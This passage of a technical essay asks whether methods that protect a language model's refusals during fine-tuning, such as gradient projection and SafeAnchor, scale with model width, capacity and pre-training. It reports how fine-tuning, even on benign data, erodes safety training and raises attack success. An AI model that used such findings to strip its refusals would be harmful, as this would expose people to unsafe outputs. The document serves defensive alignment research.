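A direction can become more sensitive without moving. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix about a hundredfold in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' paper, which describes alignment as fragile because it is sharply curved from the start. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue in one MLP matrix of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Attack success reached up to 85.7 per cent after training on 100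 benign examples.

If the increase is real, a step that would have done harm of 0.01 along that direction before fine-tuning would do 0.11 afterwards. But the sharpening could be a symptom of lost refusals rather than their cause, because Guo, Chen and colleagues compute the matrix from the gradient of a fixed refusal, and that gradient grows when the model gives the refusal a lower probability. Likewise, safety training may have caused the earlier flattening by making the refusals easier to predict. Computing the matrix on answers sampled from the model would help to separate these explanations.

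ASAM, a curvature-aware method, looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes. Both ASAM and LoRA reduced the early decline in safety, but their protection weakened with larger fine-tuning datasets.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes another way that protecting a fixed subspace can fail. Fine-tuning can weaken the activations that harmful prompts produce within the cone of refusal directions, or move them towards its edge. It then becomes easier to make the model answer those prompts, even if the cone has barely rotated.

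### Keeping old directions or dropping them

When sensitive directions turn during training, a developer who recomputes them and also keeps protecting the old ones can quickly use up the free dimensions. In the two-weight example, the first step turns the sensitive direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). These two directions span the whole plane, so protecting both stops training after one step, with a task loss of 0.41, even though a safe path to a loss of 0.125 exists.

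SPF's maths training ran for about 584 steps. If a developer kept ten directions from every step and all of them were new, a layer of width 4,096 would be full at step 410. If nine of every ten repeated earlier directions, the protected set would reach about 590 directions by the end of training, or 14 per cent of the layer. The measured rotations don't show which case is closer to the truth. Estimation noise makes the problem worse, because a developer who keeps every direction also keeps those that come from noise.

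SafeAnchor has room to protect more directions, since four unmerged sets of eight would take up at most 32 of an adapter's 131,072 coordinates. But protecting just eight already removed a noticeable share of the domain gains, so protecting up to 24 more could reduce those gains further if new tasks rely on them.

Dropping old directions keeps the protected set small, and it is the right choice in the two-weight example because refusals no longer depend on the old direction alone. But it weakens the guarantee. A fixed input projector preserves the response to stored prompts exactly, whereas a recomputed one only limits how much the safety loss rises at each step, and only for behaviour that appears in the current safety examples.

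Small losses can also accumulate. SafeAnchor's penalty compares the model with its state before the current domain, not with the original model, so it does not correct damage from earlier domains. This may contribute to the loss of about two safety points per domain in the longer run.

Recomputing also requires the developer to keep examples of every protected behaviour and use them throughout later training. In one comparison, using SPF to protect refusals alone increased training time by 28 per cent, from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours. If each further behaviour added as much, protecting 100 of them would take about 29 times as much GPU time as training without SPF. If each behaviour needed ten separate directions, the 100 behaviours would occupy 1,000 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions at any one time. The number of dimensions required would then depend on how many behaviours the developer wants to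 preserve, not on how many updates the model has received.

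## Does the room grow with model size?

A larger model has more dimensions for a growing list of protected behaviours, but nearly all the safety experiments so far used models with one to nine billion parameters. A model fifty times larger has fifty times the room if we count parameters, but less if we count width, which grows much more slowly.

### Width grows slowly

A square weight matrix in a layer of width m has m² entries, so the number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers. Developers usually add layers as they widen a model, so width grows more slowly than the square root of N. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that N grew as m^2.52 in the Chinchilla family of language models. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many parameters is only 50^(1/2.52) = 4.7 times as wide. They also note that models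 seem to have grown mainly in depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters, which would make the gain in width even smaller.

The table shows what happens if width grows fourfold while parameters grow from 8 to 405 billion, about the span of Meta's Llama 3 family. It assumes every matrix has inputs of the hidden width.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 405 billion | 51× |
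| Input directions per layer | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4× |
| Updates of ten directions that fit | 409 | 1,638 | 4× |
| Weights locked by one direction in every layer | 2 million | 25 million | 13× |

The larger model has 51 times as many weights, but each protected input direction locks 13 times as many of them, so there is room for only about four times as many protected directions. If each checkpoint uses up forty new directions and a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, the larger model's wider layer fills in twelve weeks, compared with three for the smaller model's layer.

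A fourfold increase in width can still make a large difference. After 400 updates of ten directions each, the theoretical slowdown factor is 43 in a layer of width 4,096 and 1.3 in one of width 16,384. This assumes that an update still needs only ten directions in the wider layer.

There is some reason to doubt that larger models have room for many more protected behaviours. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues for changes to activations fell in inverse proportion to their rank at every model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at least for ranks 2 to 80. If a protected behaviour had this spectrum across the whole width, covering 90 per cent of their sum would take about 1,680 of 4,096 directions, or 5,860 of 16,384. The wider layer would then have room for 2.8 unrelated behaviours, compared with 2.4 in the narrower one. This is a pessimistic illustration, because refusals may be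 more concentrated than general text, but nobody has measured how the number of directions they need changes with width.

### Storage grows with parameters

Counting by parameters also measures something real. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The measurement works as follows:

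1. Draw 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so the sequence carries 704.
2. Train a model on many such sequences, and compute how many bits it would take to write each one down with the help of the model's predictions.
3. Count the saving as memorised. If a sequence now takes 4 bits instead of 704, the model has memorised 700 bits of it.
4. Add up the savings, repeat with larger datasets, and take the highest total as the model's capacity.

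The total stopped rising once the dataset was large enough, at an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8.

Capacity followed the parameter count much more closely than the width. In models with eight layers, doubling the width from 128 to 256 multiplied the parameter count by 3.7 and the capacity by 3.9. At a fixed width of 256, going from one layer to eight multiplied the capacity by 6.6.

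Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 bits with random labels and a different family of transformers, though capacity rose roughly linearly with parameter count in that study too. For adapters, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per trained parameter on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treats this as a lower bound. That figure doesn't account for what the model lost when the adapter stored new information.

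The limit set by width comes from methods that protect input directions, such as Gradient Projection Memory, and not from the model itself. A less restrictive method could in principle use storage that those methods lock. How much of that storage is available depends on how much pre-training has already used.

### Parameters left unused

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about seven terabytes of text, which is 1,900 times its capacity. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the datasets grew further, the models stored less about each passage and more about general patterns. A heavily trained model may therefore have almost no empty storage, however many parameters it has.

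The same 15 trillion training tokens amount to 1,875 per parameter for the smaller model in the table and 37 for the larger one. This ratio is a better guide to spare room than the parameter count. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, the larger model may be just as full as the smaller one.

Comparing bits of text with bits of capacity doesn't show how much room remains, though. Even 20 tokens contain far more than 3.6 bits, and a model can often discard memorised details without losing any important ability. The practical test is whether a trained model can learn something new while retaining what it learned before.

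Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, ran that test on small models. They trained one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To prevent forgetting, they penalised changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by losing some English.

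This matters for projection, which is a stricter constraint than the penalty. The penalty lets the weights move in any direction as long as the predictions stay the same. If training with the penalty can't reach a good compromise, training that also forbids some directions is unlikely to reach one.

Marek and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones forgot less. This supports the idea that larger models have more room for protected updates, but larger models also generally need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so their advantage may come from less training per parameter. Preserving old predictions also reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

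A more realistic experiment fine-tuned a Llama chat model with one billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. The penalty almost entirely prevented drops in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. This gives some reason for optimism, because even a small commercial model had room for a substantial new skill. However, the experiment did not test refusals, and it added only one skill, so it does not show whether a model has room for hundreds of updates.

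*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) tests whether early training makes later learning harder. Harwani and Zheng trained simple image networks on random labels and then mostly on correct ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. In large enough networks, the gap nearly vanished, and the units most active in the two phases overlapped less. It looks as if the larger networks had free room and learned the new task with units they had not used for the old one.

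The benefit did not appear in their language models, which had 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more data so that size would not automatically create spare capacity. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that started with English.

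They attribute this to limited capacity, but their training schedule makes that uncertain. The English-first models took 2.3 times as many training steps on English in total, so extra practice may explain the result, although Harwani and Zheng say each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge. The models also read only 1.4 to 2.9 bytes of text per parameter. If a byte of text carries about one bit of information, that is less than the 3.6 bits a parameter can store. The models may therefore have had spare capacity that training failed to use, which would also be a problem for projection, because it makes the available directions harder to use.

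### How pre-training makes weights more sensitive

Long pre-training can also turn harmless directions into harmful ones. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. The base model kept improving as it trained on more text. But after fine-tuning on dialogues, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following and 2 per cent lower on science questions than the one from 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

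To find the cause, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

Their theory explains how this can happen. A network with two layers, which only multiply by d × d matrices, learns the features of a task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let feature n have strength σ. Learning it lowers the loss by σ², but also creates a new way for noise to do damage. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², the extra expected damage is 2dγ²σ. The net change in the noisy model's loss is therefore

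(2dγ² − σ)σ,

which is positive once σ falls below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, for example, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the clean loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 of expected damage.

This also applies to wider networks. If d grows to 400 and the noise in each weight stays the same, the threshold rises to 2, so learning carries a penalty for more features. The threshold stays at 0.5 only if γ² shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The earlier calculation with many small curvatures depended on step size in the same way.

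The decline did not appear in OLMo models with seven billion parameters, which were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may avoid the decline or reach it later. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, whereas the 7B models were trained on at most about 430 per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, a model with seven billion parameters would reach that point at 17.5 trillion tokens. This is speculative, but developers already train models of about that size on 15 trillion.

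Fine-tuning with smaller steps can delay the damage, though the model may learn the new task less well. Projection might do better by removing only the sensitive part of each update. But if pre-training keeps adding sensitive directions, the developer has to protect more of them or accept more damage.

### More features than dimensions

A model can represent many more features than a layer has independent directions. A feature is anything the model registers about a text, such as a word or a concept. The model fits in the extra features through superposition, in which features have directions that overlap slightly.

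Liu and colleagues studied this with a small network trained to compress n features into m numbers and recover them. When n is much larger than m, some pair of features must have a cosine of at least about 1/√m. Their network kept about m²/2 features close to this minimum. They then measured the overlap between token vectors in the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap and the part of the loss that depends on model size both fell roughly as 1/m, which fits their argument that overlap between features is an important source of error.

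Widening a layer from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions raises the number of features it can hold from 8.4 million to 134 million, by the m²/2 estimate. Strict projection can't make much use of this sixteenfold gain, because it runs out of free dimensions once the number of independent protected features equals the layer's width. That happens at 4,096 features in the narrower layer, or one in 2,048 of those it could hold, and at 16,384 in the wider layer, or one in 8,192.

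Because of superposition, a wider layer may not have emptier directions either. If n features of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, their squared lengths add up to n, so each direction carries a squared length of n/m. With 50,000 tokens in a layer of width 4,096, that is about 12. If a model filled its layer to the m²/2 estimate, each direction would carry m/2, which is 2,048 in the narrower layer and 8,192 in the wider one.

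By the same sum, each feature has only 1/m of its squared length along any one direction, so in a wider layer it depends less on that direction. A small change is therefore less likely to erase any particular feature, even though it affects more features. This helps methods that tolerate small amounts of interference, but not methods that forbid it.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies similar reasoning to facts. A model forgets a fact when training raises a wrong answer's score, relative to the right answer's, by more than the right answer's original lead. Part of that shift behaves like random interference, with a variance proportional to 1/d in a layer of width d, so quadrupling the width halves its typical size. Another part pushes systematically towards the answers in the new data, and averaging over more dimensions doesn't remove it. The random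 part also stops shrinking if the number of interfering facts, M, grows in proportion to the width, because its typical size is proportional to √(M/d) when those facts interfere independently.

### Do larger models forget less?

Earlier studies suggested that larger models have more room. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found in 2022 that larger pre-trained models forgot less, perhaps because their internal representations became more orthogonal. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) also found less forgetting in larger models, on sequences of five and fifteen varied tasks. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the result from Ramasesh and colleagues alongside one by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that wide networks forget less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. If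 the benefit comes from width, the largest language models may gain less than their size suggests, because they have grown mainly in depth.

More recent results are mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size improved on the new task only by losing some of those abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models after several kinds of post-training and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. Smaller models forgot more in a few areas, most clearly in how they cited sources.

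*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew. But *RL's Razor* cites what appears to be an earlier version of the same study as evidence that forgetting decreases with size. Forgetting is hard to compare across sizes partly because a larger model usually starts with higher scores and so has more points to lose. It can lose more points than a small model and still score higher afterward.

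Unlearning experiments, in which a developer deliberately removes some of a model's knowledge, come closer to a controlled comparison. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), models of different sizes forgot the target material to a similar degree, but the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. This suggests larger models can separate one change from another more cleanly, although they may also have started with stronger abilities.

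If larger models already had ample harmless directions, efforts to create more should help them less. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a pre-training method that favours weights where small changes do little damage. The method reduced forgetting, and its advantage over ordinary training did not shrink as the models grew, so larger models within the tested range still benefited from being made less sensitive.

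None of these comparisons tests strict projection, so we can't infer from them how many protected updates a large model would hold. But they do give reason to doubt that forgetting will fade with size alone.

### Safe behaviour may revert faster in larger models

Refusals could follow a different pattern from general abilities, because developers teach them with far less data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety scores fell faster once the unsafe training began. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. They call this effect "rebound" and interpret it as a tendency to return to what the model learned in pre-training.

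In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger models and then levelled off more. The initial fall was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 3 trillion tokens than in those trained on 2 trillion, which fits the finding that longer pre-training makes weights more sensitive.

Ji and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem about data compression. When new data disturbs a model, the change in how well it compresses each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data is a million times larger than the safety data, compression of the safety data worsens about a million times more. But the theorem treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning uses only the newest one. The theorem also doesn't predict that larger models rebound more. The evidence for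 that claim comes from three Qwen models, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether the effect grows with parameter count to future work.

A simpler explanation for the steeper fall is that larger models often need fewer examples to learn something, just as they need fewer random directions to reach the d90 threshold. A model that learns quickly from unsafe answers will lose its refusals quickly, whether or not anything pulls it back towards pre-training. Under either explanation, a larger model's extra dimensions do not protect refusals by themselves, because ordinary training can use whichever directions reduce the loss fastest.

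### Testing projection at scale

To test whether larger models have more room for protected updates, researchers would need to vary model size while holding training tokens per parameter constant. They could then protect the same refusals to the same standard in each model and record how many directions that takes, how much it slows learning, and how many updates fit before performance drops. Repeating the experiment at a fixed size with different amounts of pre-training would show how much of any gain came from unused parameters.

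Curvature can already be measured in much larger models than the safety experiments have used. In tests by Granziol and Juarev on two Qwen models, each Lanczos step took less than 2 per cent longer than computing the product Hv alone. Using the same method on refusal prompts in models with 8 and 100 billion parameters would show whether the total curvature for refusals grows more slowly than the parameter count. Under the random-update theorem, the larger model can gain from its size only if this condition holds.
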